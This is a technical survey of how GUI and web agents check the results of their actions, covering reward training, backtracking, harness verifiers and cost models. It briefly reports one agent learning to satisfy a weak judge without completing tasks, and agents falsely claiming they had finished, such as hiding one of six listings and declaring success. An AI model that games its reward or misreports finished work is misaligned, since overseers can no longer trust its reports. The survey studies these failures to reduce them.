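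Going through the conditions checks a result against the task, which might have caught the wrong town in the dentist run. None of the phrase searches measured whether the agent also compared the screen with the expected effect of its last action, so it's unknown whether the reward encouraged that kind of check.

The average run also shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9. That could mean fewer loops and more direct routes, or more actions in each step. The training encourages chaining because a run that reaches the step limit gets no reward. The limit was 15 model calls in the first stage and 30 in the second, and a call with three actions counts the same as a call with one. An agent that checks the screen after every click therefore reaches the limit sooner.

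Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened habits the model already had. Yang and colleagues found that all of the reasoning patterns appeared early in training and then became more frequent and longer. The starting point mattered most on difficult tasks, where reinforcement learning raised success by 22.3 points when it followed the imitation stage but by only 2.3 points without it. If a model never checks its last action, GRPO has no checking to reinforce.

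Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which trained the model to imitate only its successful runs from live practice. Unlike GRPO, this method makes no use of failed attempts. The model's test success rate fell steadily to below 30%, while that of the model trained with GRPO rose above 50%. (Both figures exclude tasks cut short by blocked pages or lost connections, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

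This fits the argument that training only on successes leaves a model unprepared for failure, but doesn't prove it, because the imitation method also lacked the step that discards groups of attempts that all received the same reward. Removing that step made GRPO less stable too. Runs that the judge wrongly approved may also have added to the decline.

The choice of judge matters for GRPO too. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, training rewards went up but test success went down. The agent had learned to satisfy the judge without completing the task. They avoided the problem by training a judge of the same size on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and the resulting agent averaged 68.3%.

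### A message for every action

OpenWebRL's agent also receives a text message about each action, which the harness produces without a model. Just before an action, the harness records the page's address, the number of open tabs, the scroll position and the field with keyboard focus. For a click, it also records the page element under the pointer. It then performs the action, inspects the page again and applies a fixed rule for that type of action to determine the message.

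| Action | What the harness examines | What the message can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Element under the pointer, address, open tabs | A click that opened no page | A link that opened the wrong page |
| Typing | Text sent, and text now in the field | A field that altered or rejected the text | Correct text in the wrong field |
| Scroll | Scroll position before and after | A page already at its end | Whether anything useful came into view |
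| Key press | Keys sent, address before and after | Enter that opened no page | A search that returned the wrong results |

The rules describe only what changed, regardless of what the agent intended, and they can raise false alarms. Many filters update a list without opening a new page, so a working filter can get the same "no visible navigation" note as a broken button.

The messages are especially useful for chains because they record some of what happened on the intermediate pages, which the model never sees. For example, an agent might type a town into a search form, pick a date and press Enter, and the site might replace the town with its default. The final screenshot shows results for the wrong place, and the message from the typing step shows that the field contained the wrong text before the search began. That message arrives too late to stop the search, but it can help the agent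 fix the mistake.

To measure the value of the messages, Yang and colleagues trained a version of the model without them. They also trained one version without the model's earlier reasoning and another without a second screenshot. These tests used the shorter, 15-step training.

| Version | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Without messages | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
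| Without earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| With two screenshots | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |

On each benchmark alone, the drops of 5.2, 8.0 and 6.6 points without the messages are hard to distinguish from chance. Over all 1,045 tasks combined, the loss is about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points that doesn't account for differences between training runs. Some of the loss may also come from the switch to working without the messages, because every version started from the same imitation-trained model, which had learned from runs that included them.

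Adding the second screenshot increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours without a consistent gain. A model that isn't trained to compare two screenshots may benefit little from the second one.

Yang and colleagues do not report results for a version limited to one action per step. The rise to 68.4% therefore shows that an agent can improve a great deal while chaining actions, but not whether it would have improved more or less without chaining. Testing a one-action version would also show whether the messages matter more in chains. If they do, removing them should reduce a one-action agent's performance less.

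A full experiment would need four versions of the agent. Two would take one action per step and two would chain actions, and one of each pair would be trained with an extra reward for correctly judging its last actions. The limit on each attempt would have to count individual actions rather than model calls, so that agents that check the screen more often could still take as many actions. Comparing the four versions would separate the benefit of seeing the screen after every action from the benefit of learning to check.

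### A small penalty for useless clicks

A reward for the whole run doesn't identify which action went wrong. In its training on live websites, *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also judges each step. A step that fails outright gets a small penalty, such as 0.001. A step is not penalised if it changes the page's address or clicks a working control. Otherwise, the system compares the screenshots from before and after the step. If they are identical, it penalises the step. If they differ, it has a model judge whether the change was progress.

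The order of these tests leaves gaps. A click on a real button that does nothing is not penalized, because the system never compares the screenshots. Neither is a click on the wrong link, because the address changes. The penalty mostly discourages clicks on empty parts of the page. It applies to the failed click itself, so an agent that doesn't notice the failure is penalized for that only if it clicks there again.

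GRPO can magnify a penalty as small as 0.001. Suppose five attempts at a task earn the same score from the judge, and one of them contains a single useless click. If training adds the penalty to the total reward, that attempt gets an advantage of −2 and the other four get +0.5 each. The penalty alone determines these advantages, although it hardly affects them when the judge's scores differ. This effect disappears if the developers discard groups with equal scores before adding penalties.

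On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, training with this reward helped a 32-billion-parameter model solve 38.1% of tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 27.4%. Its success rate on single attempts rose by about 8 percentage points. The model had practised on the same tasks it was tested on, though without the answers. Guo and colleagues didn't report results without the step penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed to the gain.

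### Learning to go back

Noticing a mistake helps little if the agent can't undo it. In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to check the result of every action and return to the previous page if the action was wrong. A fixed rule first checks that the action was valid and that the page changed. A trained judge model then compares the pages before and after to decide whether the action helped. If the action fails either check, another trained model proposes a different one.

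To collect failure data, Wu and colleagues ran their action model on the training tasks and kept the actions that didn't match the recordings. This produced 27,463 wrong actions on Mobile3M, a collection of recorded phone apps. Mobile3M stores the page that each possible action on a screen leads to, so the judge could learn from the actual page opened by a wrong tap.

Checking and backtracking raised task success on Mobile3M from 48.5% to 54.1%. Almost all of the gain came from the trained judge. The rule that the page must change added less than half a percentage point, which suggests that few of this agent's mistakes left the screen unchanged.

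For every 1,000 actions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

- The agent got 195 actions wrong.
- The checks caught 85 of these and missed 110.
- They also objected to 28 correct actions.
- The agent fixed 24 of the wrong actions and spoiled 8 of the correct ones.

The chance that the agent noticed and repaired a wrong action, $r$ in the earlier formula, was therefore about 24 in 195, or 12%. The true value may be somewhat higher, because the test counts any departure from the recording as wrong, even if it leads to the same place. Tasks averaged 4.8 actions, so the net gain of 16 correct actions per 1,000 should raise the share of flawless runs by about 3.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues measured a rise of just under 4 points.

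They also tested the system without real result pages, so the judge was given the old screenshot with a box or arrow marking the action. Task success rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 5.65 when the judge had the real pages. A marked-up screenshot shows what the agent did but not what happened next. This is good evidence that checking works by looking at the outcome, and that thinking harder about the action is a poor substitute. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the judge was also given marked-up screenshots during testing.

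Checking roughly halved the agent's speed. It also made typing slightly less accurate, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how little a page changes when text appears in a field. Many short chains begin with typing.

BacktrackAgent reconsiders only the latest action, but an agent may not notice a mistake until several pages later. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to any earlier page in its run. After each action, the model judges the new page and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it chooses one from the list of pages it has visited, and the harness reopens that page's address.

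The researchers fine-tuned two small models on runs by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. They compared agents that could roll back with agents that had only the browser's "back" action. Mind2Web-Live is another set of tasks on live websites.

| Model | Mind2Web-Live: ordinary | Mind2Web-Live: rollback | WebVoyager: ordinary | WebVoyager: rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 20.8% | 21.7% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
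| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 13.4% | 20.8% | 28.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, not fine-tuned | 24.5% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 51.9% |

Llama's gain on Mind2Web-Live is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but the other results are also improvements. Agents had to recover from a bad state in 19% of tasks without rollback and 7% with it. The larger model improved without fine-tuning, so part of the benefit comes from the procedure rather than from what the small models learned.

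The agents read pages as text. Reopening a page's address can't cancel an order or unsend a message, and it may lose a filter that the site doesn't store in the address. Zhang and colleagues leave irreversible actions to future work.

### Invented, recorded and live failures

*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes how an early wrong action leads an agent to pages that no expert visited, so successful demonstrations don't show it what to do there. Developers can fill this gap with invented failures, recorded failures or failures that occur during live practice.

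| Source of failures | Examples | What supplies the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | VeriGUI | The original recording | The screen doesn't show what the mistake would really do |
| Recorded from models | Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | A known solution or recording | The failures go out of date as the model improves |
| Live practice | Yang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues | Mostly a judge's verdict on the whole run | Noisy, expensive and vague about which step failed |

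Invented failures are easy to produce and come with exact labels, and in VeriGUI they improved recovery on similar cases. Recorded failures show what mistakes look like, but someone or something has to explain them, and the model that failed is a poor choice for this. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that if a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, nothing in the agent's input contradicts its plan, so its self-critique tends to repeat the plan. Much the same happened in the dentist run, even though the wrong town's name was on the screen.

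Developers therefore bring in outside information. Chen and colleagues gave the correct actions to a larger model. Bu and colleagues collected runs from several desktop agents and had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning with the help of separate critics. *Q-Reflector* (2026) shows that reliable labels take a lot of work when there is no recorded solution. GPT-5.2 judged whether each phone action had produced the intended change, and the researchers then checked and corrected its judgments. This produced 880 examples, 368 of them failures, while Wu and colleagues could label tens of thousands automatically.

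No study has trained the same model on all three kinds of failure, and the existing results measure different things. The closest is BacktrackAgent's comparison of real and marked-up pages, in which real outcomes worked better. GUI-Reflection, described in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), combines kinds of failure by first training a model on errors constructed from successful runs and then continuing with online practice.

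OpenWebRL's messages could provide labels for chained actions with little extra work, though its training doesn't yet use them. When a field contains different text from what the agent typed, the harness can identify which action in the chain went wrong. A developer could ask the model to name that action from the next screenshot alone, and reward correct answers.

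## Checks built into the software around the model

OpenWebRL's messages come from fixed rules in the harness, so a developer could add them to most web agents without retraining the model. Some other harnesses return a screenshot after every action and leave the model to interpret it. Stricter ones use a separate model call to judge the result, or don't let the agent finish until a new screenshot shows that its changes took effect.

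### A picture with every action

openJiuwen, the Huawei desktop harness described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, adds a picture of the window, taken 0.8 seconds later, to the success mark it returns for each click, keystroke, scroll or drag. The model can then judge the effect from the picture. If the harness can't bring the target window to the front, it sends no input and reports a failure. Otherwise, the text could end up in whichever window had the keyboard focus. None of this takes an extra model call.

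The Huawei team removed the picture, the mark and the failure report from its agent, which uses Claude Opus 5, and ran it on 49 tasks in a word processor and an image editor. It completed 47, while the full version had completed all 49. In one failed task, the agent misread which letters to convert to lowercase. In the other, the benchmark's export step failed after the agent had saved and checked the image. Neither failure came from a missing check. Because the full version had a perfect score, a second run could only match or lower it.

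Removing the automatic pictures had a clearer effect on cost, because the agent asked for pictures itself. On the 26 image-editing tasks, its requests to see the screen rose from 61 to 195, its model calls from 331 to 513 and its estimated cost by 57%, while the time per task hardly changed. Opus 5 kept checking even when each check took an extra call. A model that checks less readily might not, but the team tested no other model.

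On the web, a screenshot taken after 0.8 seconds may show a page that is still loading. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent for live websites whose harness waits 1 to 8 seconds after opening a page, moving on as soon as the page has settled.

Pictures don't help within a chain if the model receives them only at the end. A harness can stop the chain by rejecting any action based on an outdated view, as Vardanyan's does with its numbered page elements. *Nexus* (2026) reports a small test in which an agent observed a page with option A selected, and a separate program then switched the selection to B. If the harness had taken a newer snapshot in the meantime, it rejected the agent's action in both attempts. Otherwise, the action went through with B selected, although the agent had meant A. To protect a chain, the harness would therefore need to take a snapshot after every action.

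### Finding the change before judging it

A new screenshot helps little if the model misses what changed. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, studied agents that include a reflector, a separate model call that compares the screens before and after an action and decides whether it worked. With the model GUI-Owl-32B, the reflector's wrong judgments caused 61 of 223 failed runs. In 43 of those 61, the reflector misidentified what had changed on the screen.

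Their method splits the reflector's work into two model calls. Before the first, ordinary image-processing code compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ. The model then describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as an updated clock. Its input includes where the agent clicked but not what the click was meant to achieve. In the second call, the model receives the intended action, the descriptions and the marked screenshots, and gives the verdict.

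| Model | OSWorld-Verified: one-stage reflector | OSWorld-Verified: two-stage | WindowsAgentArena: one-stage reflector | WindowsAgentArena: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 37.8% | 44.9% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 38.4% | 31.6% | 37.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.4% | 59.7% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Seed-1.8 | 44.9% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

The gains average 5.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 tasks on Windows computers. Each score is the mean of three runs that differed little, so the gains are good evidence that a better check raises task success. Tasks took 15.8% longer on OSWorld-Verified and 13.3% longer on WindowsAgentArena.

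Tests with parts of the method removed suggest why it works. On OSWorld-Verified, GUI-Owl-32B succeeded on 37.9% of tasks with the one-stage reflector, 38.1% with only the boxes added, 42.1% with only the two stages added, and 44.8% with both. Revealing the intended action in the first stage lowered success to 43.5%. This fits the idea that a model tends to report the change it has been led to expect, but the difference is only about five tasks. Removing the screenshots from the second stage lowered success to 34.3%, below the one-stage reflector, so a written description of the change is evidently a poor substitute for them.

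Better detection can also prevent false alarms. In one task, the agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked beside the 2, and a thin text cursor appeared. The one-stage reflector reported no change, so the agent repeated the click until it failed the task. The two-stage reflector detected the cursor, and the agent completed the task.

The second stage has three possible verdicts: success, which includes partial success, and two kinds of failure. Its instructions also let the model assume success when a click changes nothing visible, since correct clicks sometimes have no visible effect. This builds a mild overoptimistic bias into the harness.

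### A verdict for unclear cases

*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent of the same name, in which the main model outputs an expected outcome with each action. A lighter model compares this outcome with the screens before and after the action and chooses one of five verdicts, including a separate one for insufficient evidence.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the agent does next |
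|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | The expected change appeared | Continues |
| FAILED | The action had no effect, or the expected result is missing | Makes a new plan |
| DRIFTED | The agent has reached a screen that doesn't fit the task | Recovers or stops |
| UNEXPECTED | The screen changed in another way than predicted | Reasons from what is now on the screen |
| UNKNOWN | The evidence is insufficient | Looks again without assuming success |

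An agent that expected dentists near 98011 and got a list from Quincy could receive UNEXPECTED, which fits better than VeriGUI's NO_CHANGE.

Coati also checks the agent's claim to have finished. Over three rounds of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, it rejected 61 such claims, and the agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks. With the checks, 16 of 299 declared completions were false (5.4%), compared with 9 of 112 (8.0%) without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success was no higher with the checks, averaging 86.5% over the three rounds, compared with 89.7% in the single round without them.

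Like the model, the harness can report a task as done without confirming it. In an earlier version of Coati, two completion checks timed out, and the harness reported both tasks as done. It now reports a task as unverified when its check times out.

### Confirming what was saved

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, which applies a stricter rule to the end of a task. TaskVM turns the user's request into a list of values the agent must set and facts it must not change. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier examines new screenshots of the applications. The harness marks the task complete only if the screenshots show the new values and the protected facts are unchanged. The verifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, but it runs on the same model, so both may miss the same errors.

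In a test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every applicable requirement in 21, while a direct agent using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 18. The direct agent often stopped before a website had finished saving its changes. TaskVM's stricter process took 19,960 seconds in total, about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent's 9,010.

The extra time is better established than the benefit. TaskVM's lead of three tasks out of 36 could be chance, and some of the requirements favour it, such as undoing a change on request, which the direct agent has no command to do. When judged only on whether the required values were correct at the end, TaskVM succeeded in 22 tasks and the direct agent in 20.

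### What a screenshot can't show

TaskVM's verifier can confirm only what appears on a screen. The state that matters may be in another tab, a file, a closed mail folder or a record that no list displays. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, expresses the problem as a probability. Take a group of runs whose final screens look the same, although some of them failed in a way that the screen doesn't show. A checker that sees only this screen can't tell which runs failed, so within the group

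$$P(\text{accepted and failed}) = P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{failed})$$

If 10% of runs failed and the checker accepts 80% of runs whether or not they succeeded, it wrongly accepts 8% of all runs. It can lower this figure only by accepting fewer runs, which means rejecting more good ones too. To tell failed runs from good ones, it needs other evidence, which may mean opening the tab, reading the file or looking up the record.

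Abrich also trained a small model to recognise failed desktop runs from their first and last screenshots. On 160 runs in four applications that were not in its training data, it caught 52% of the failures and wrongly rejected 7% of the successful runs. About 45% of the failures involved files, mail folders or settings that the screenshots didn't show.

Long lists cause similar trouble. In one test of Coati, the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". It hid one of six and claimed to have finished. The other five were further down the page, and the check of the final screen accepted the claim. In another task, the check rejected correct work three times because no single screen could show all six items. Ying and colleagues solved the first problem by having the harness record which items the agent had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list.

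Abrich's CommitJIT harness gathers stronger evidence in stages. After the agent saves a record, the harness looks for the saved values or a confirmation number on the same screen. If that isn't enough, it can reopen the record, read it in a separate browser session or, where the application allows, query the database. The final receipt records the weakest kind of evidence used in the run. *VeriCUA* (2026) applies a similar idea to scoring runs. A second agent collects screenshots as evidence for each criterion, and the judge uses the last screenshots of the original run only if that agent finds none.

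Requiring more evidence reduces false claims of success, but it can also leave more work unconfirmed. CommitJIT's results vary widely between three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Wrongly confirmed: without CommitJIT | Wrongly confirmed: with CommitJIT | Correctly confirmed: without CommitJIT | Correctly confirmed: with CommitJIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in business software | 5 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| 135 in health administration | 44 | 24 | 9 | 5 |
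| 12 clinical | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the clinical tasks, CommitJIT removed every false claim by not confirming any run. It could check that a note existed, but not whether the medical judgment in it was sound. Abrich runs the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it.

### When an action works but the agent doesn't know

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and repeat an action that has already worked. This may happen if the agent crashes just after saving a record, or if a website carries out a request but its reply gets lost.

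CommitJIT is a wrapper, meaning software added around the model. It writes a note to disk before each save so that a restarted agent can find out whether the save went through. The first version of *Screenshots Are Not State* reported that, after a crash, agents without the wrapper entered a record twice in 10 of 16 episodes with GPT-6.2 Sol and in 11 of 16 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported no duplicates in 16 episodes with the wrapper.

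Abrich has since retracted this result. The agents without the wrapper had received only the page's form controls and links, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. In a new test with GPT-6.2 Sol, every agent also received the page's text and could keep notes, although the crash erased them. None of the 32 episodes produced a duplicate, with or without the wrapper. Without the wrapper, the restarted agent always received page text containing the saved record before it saved anything else. The wrapper's remaining advantage was using 100 model calls instead of 280.

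Several conditions changed between the two tests, so the page text may not be the whole explanation. The new test also covers only records that the application lists in plain text. Zero duplicates in 32 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Still, the retraction shows that a wrapper can look effective merely because the comparison agent lacked basic information.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a way to handle lost replies. After an unclear error, the harness checks whether the intended change has taken place before trying again. If it has, the agent moves on; if it hasn't, the harness repeats the action; and if the answer is unknown, the harness waits and checks again. A repeated request carries the same identifier as the original, so a server that supports such identifiers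 can ignore the duplicate.

The researchers tested this with simulated tool calls rather than in a browser, using 25 runs per condition. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a repeated side effect fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking, so these figures may overstate the gain over an ordinary agent.

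The check seems to matter more than the retry. In a separate test on the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions:

| After an unclear error | Task success | Runs with a repeated side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | 20% |

A web agent could follow the same rule by opening the user's order history before clicking "Buy" a second time. If the order went through but the confirmation never appeared, VeriGUI's training could encourage the agent to mistake the unchanged screen for a failure and buy the item twice.

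### What the model still has to do

A developer can add these checks to a new model without collecting training data. A good harness can also make a large difference. openJiuwen scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model and the same limit of 100 steps. But openJiuwen also gathers information before it starts and keeps track of unsaved work, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking actions.

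The model still has to interpret the evidence. In one run that Ma and colleagues present, the agent had to export an image as "export.jpg". The reflector detected that the name had become "export.jpg.jpg", but attributed this to the system's normal behaviour and approved the step.

An agent can fail to fix an error even when the reflector correctly detects it. In another run, the agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide. The reflector detected that the text had moved instead, but the agent didn't undo the change and eventually saved the slide with the wrong layout. Training on corrected failures targets this weakness more directly.

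A change to the harness can also disrupt a model trained without it. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters on simple web tasks from MiniWoB++. They then reversed the order in which the harness listed the same information, and success fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. They describe an agent's expected score $J$, which also includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, as

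$$J = C - M$$

where $C$ is the best score that any model could reach with the harness, and $M$ is how far the current model falls short of it. Training with a fixed harness changes only $M$, while a new harness can change both.

In one experiment, the new harness let the model send two clicks in one step. This raised $C$ slightly but $M$ much more, so the model at first did worse. After further training with the new harness, it did better than it had before the change, and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training with single clicks. This comes close to the missing comparison between chained and single actions, although neither copy was trained specifically to verify. The result suggests that a model can learn to use short chains well, at least on small artificial pages.

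Mu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pairs of harnesses, some of which had automatic checks or verification tools. They retrained the model for nine changes that had lowered its score at first but left room for improvement. All seven changes that raised $C$ helped after retraining, and the two that lowered $C$ did not. So if a new check makes a trained agent worse, it may be because the model hasn't yet learned to use it.

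## How often an agent should check

Checking takes time. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the direct agent on the same tasks, and VeriGUI-3B's runs took 26% longer than its base model's. Whether checking is worth the time depends on how often actions fail, how long a model call takes and how much harm a failure does before the agent notices it.

### A small cost model

Suppose a task needs $k$ actions in a fixed order. A model call takes $m$ seconds, an action takes $a$ seconds, and each action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Three more assumptions keep the model simple:

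- Checks are always right.
- The agent can safely repeat a failed action or restart a failed chain.
- The agent notices a failed chain only when the chain ends.

An agent that checks every action pays for one call and one action on each attempt. Something that works with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected time is

$$C_{\text{check}} = \frac{k(m+a)}{p}$$

An agent that chains pays for one call and $k$ actions on each attempt. The whole chain succeeds with probability $p^k$, so the expected time is

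$$C_{\text{chain}} = \frac{m+ka}{p^k}$$

Suppose a task needs three actions that each work 95% of the time, and each model call takes 10 seconds and each action 1 second. Checking every action then takes 34.7 seconds on average, and chaining takes 15.2. The chaining agent sometimes has to redo all three actions, but it saves two calls on every attempt. If $p$ is the probability that an action works, the two methods take equally long when $p^2 = 13/33$, or $p \approx 0.63$, and checking every action is faster only when $p$ is lower than that.

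In the model, even longer chains can save time. When each action is 95% reliable, the time per completed action is lowest with chains of ten, although 40% of those chains fail. This is because the model assumes that restarting is safe. On a real website, the actions taken after the failed one may have changed something.

### What a failed chain leaves behind

Let $D$ be the time needed to repair the effects of a failed chain before trying again. An agent goes through $(1-p^k)/p^k$ failed chains on average before one succeeds, so the expected time becomes

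$$C_{\text{chain}} = \frac{m+ka}{p^k} + D\,\frac{1-p^k}{p^k}$$

In the example, each success comes with about 0.17 failed chains. Checking every action becomes the faster method once $D$ exceeds about 118 seconds.

This figure slightly understates the case for chaining because it counts a repair even when only the last action in a chain failed. Counting only the chains in which another action followed a failed one raises the threshold to about 172 seconds.

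Chaining makes sense for most reversible actions. An agent can clear a wrong filter or retype a search in one or two steps, which takes well under a minute. But cancelling a purchase can take many minutes, and some shops don't allow it. Nobody can take back a message that the wrong person has read or undo a deletion with no backup, so $D$ has no upper limit for these actions.

The agent needs to check the page just before such an action, because checking afterwards is too late. Suppose an agent has to set a quantity, choose a delivery address and click "Buy". It can chain the first two actions, check the page, and then click. This takes 24.9 seconds on average, about 10 seconds more than chaining all three actions and 10 less than checking every action. The extra check saves time overall if a wrong order takes more than about a minute and a half to correct.

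### How long a look takes

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed the open-source agent Agent S2 on 37 desktop tasks, with GPT-4.1 as its main model. Screenshots took 1% to 4% of the time, while model calls for planning actions and reflecting on their results took 75% to 94%. In one task, 50 steps took more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds each.

Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones because each request included the history of all previous steps. The cost model doesn't account for this slowdown. An agent that checks more often builds up a longer history, which makes its later checks slower.

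Abhyankar and colleagues also had two computer science students work out the actions needed for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and group those that a person could perform correctly from the same screenshot. Grouping cut the average number of steps from 13.6 to 5.9 in spreadsheets, but only from 6.8 to 5.0 in Chrome, because applications whose actions often open new windows or change the screen offer fewer chances to group. The Chrome figures work out to about 1.4 actions per step, so a chain of three is long for a browser.

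Newer agents are faster. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting on 50 OSWorld tasks under two setups. In one, the model could send several actions at once. In the other, the harness rejected requests with more than one action and required a new screenshot after each action.

| Average per task | Several actions allowed | One action per screenshot |
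|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Time | 126.8 s | 182.7 s |
| Steps | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Actions | 19.9 | 16.5 |

This comparison used the same model with and without chaining, which the OpenWebRL experiments did not do. The extra screenshots didn't raise the score, although one run of 50 tasks could easily miss a difference of a few points. They may have prevented some wasted effort, since the agent needed fewer actions when it saw the result of each one.

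A checked action took about 11 seconds, as in the cost model. But chaining saved only 31% of the time, while the model predicts 56% for chains of three. One reason is that the agent wrote more in each response when it planned several actions, so a step took almost 18 seconds. Rejected requests may also have slowed the one-action version, in which case the true saving is even smaller.

In another test in the study, Kimi K3, an open model, became faster and scored higher with batched tool calls at its maximum reasoning setting, but slower and scored lower at the high setting. Without batching, the model could still put several actions into one block of code, so the test did not compare batching with checking every action.

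Model calls can be much shorter with a smaller model. *UI-Mate* (2026) profiles a run on a desktop computer with a 27-billion-parameter model set up for speed. The median step took 3.0 seconds, including 2.1 for the model call. At these speeds, three actions take 9.5 seconds with checking and 5.6 when chained. Checking then saves time overall if a repair takes more than about 23 seconds, down from 118. As models get faster, developers have less reason to let agents act without checking the screen.

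### When the check is wrong

Real checks make mistakes. If a check wrongly rejects a good action with probability $e$, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $T$ checks is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-e)^T$$

If a check wrongly flags 2% of good actions and its errors are independent, 64% of runs with 50 checks will have at least one false alarm. At a 5% error rate, 25 checks are enough to reach 72%. Abrich uses this calculation to argue against placing a model-based critic before every step. In practice, mistakes often share a cause, such as an unfamiliar colour scheme, so false alarms cluster in certain runs and more runs have none than independent errors would produce.

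A more reliable agent needs more accurate checks, because it makes fewer real failures to catch while false alarms stay about as frequent. Suppose a check catches 80% of failures and raises about one false alarm in a run of 50 actions. If actions work 95% of the time, the run contains 2.5 failures on average, and the check catches two of them. If actions work 99.5% of the time, the check catches only 0.2 failures per run, so it raises about five false alarms for every failure it catches.

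How the agent responds to an alarm matters just as much. Taking another screenshot and checking again adds about 10 seconds, so one false alarm per run is tolerable. At that rate, an agent that stops at the first alarm would abandon most of its good runs, and one that repeats the action might order the same thing twice.

Checking less often reduces false alarms. According to Abrich, a typical office workflow has 15 to 60 actions, but only one to three of them save or send anything. If the agent checks only those actions and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, three checks produce a false alarm in about 6% of runs. In principle, this prevents lasting damage as well as checking every action would, but the agent may take longer to notice that it is on the wrong page.

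In Abrich's own test, checking less often reduced false alarms but missed most of the failures. The test used 120 recorded desktop runs, of which 57 had failed silently. A critic that judged every step rejected all the runs, good and bad, so it was useless whether or not its errors accumulated. A smaller model checked only the actions that saved changes. Once adjusted to the look of each application, it rejected 17% to 21% of the good runs and caught 26% to 30% of the failed ones.

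Some false alarms come from looking too early. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls a step premature if the agent acts on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing, and stale if the screen changes significantly between the screenshot and the action. In both cases, the model may be wrong about the page even if it reads the screenshot correctly.

Aggarwal and colleagues made their harness faster, which caused it to take screenshots too early. Common desktop harnesses wait two seconds after each action before taking a screenshot. Removing that wait cut the time spent on actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, not counting pauses that the agent requested. But GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, took 99.0 seconds overall instead of 89.5 because it needed more steps. In one run, it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show the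 window, and requested a second one 5.8 seconds later, a longer delay than the usual two-second wait.

### Watching a plan while it runs

The same trade-off between speed and feedback applies to robots. Many robot models take camera images and an instruction and return a sequence of movements, which the robot performs without calling the model between them. A longer sequence requires fewer calls, but a robot carrying a bowl to a plate may keep moving its arm towards the plate after dropping the bowl.

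In *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a small second model that checks a robot's plan as it runs, a method they call speculative verification. The large model plans 64 movements and gives the small model a summary of the situation. As the robot moves, the small model uses this summary and the latest camera image to predict what the next movement should be. If its prediction differs too much from the planned movement, the robot drops the rest of the plan and calls the large model again. A plan takes 1.37 seconds to compute, and a check takes 0.08 seconds.

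*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that also predicts how the scene will look as the plan unfolds. A verifier compares that prediction with the real camera image, taking the instruction and the remaining movements into account, and estimates whether the rest of the plan will still work. It learned from successful runs, failed runs and good plans the researchers had deliberately spoiled. Each check takes 0.015 seconds.

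| Test | When the robot makes a new plan | Success | Planner calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative verification, simulated robot | After 8 movements | 96.0% | 14.5 | 15.9 s |
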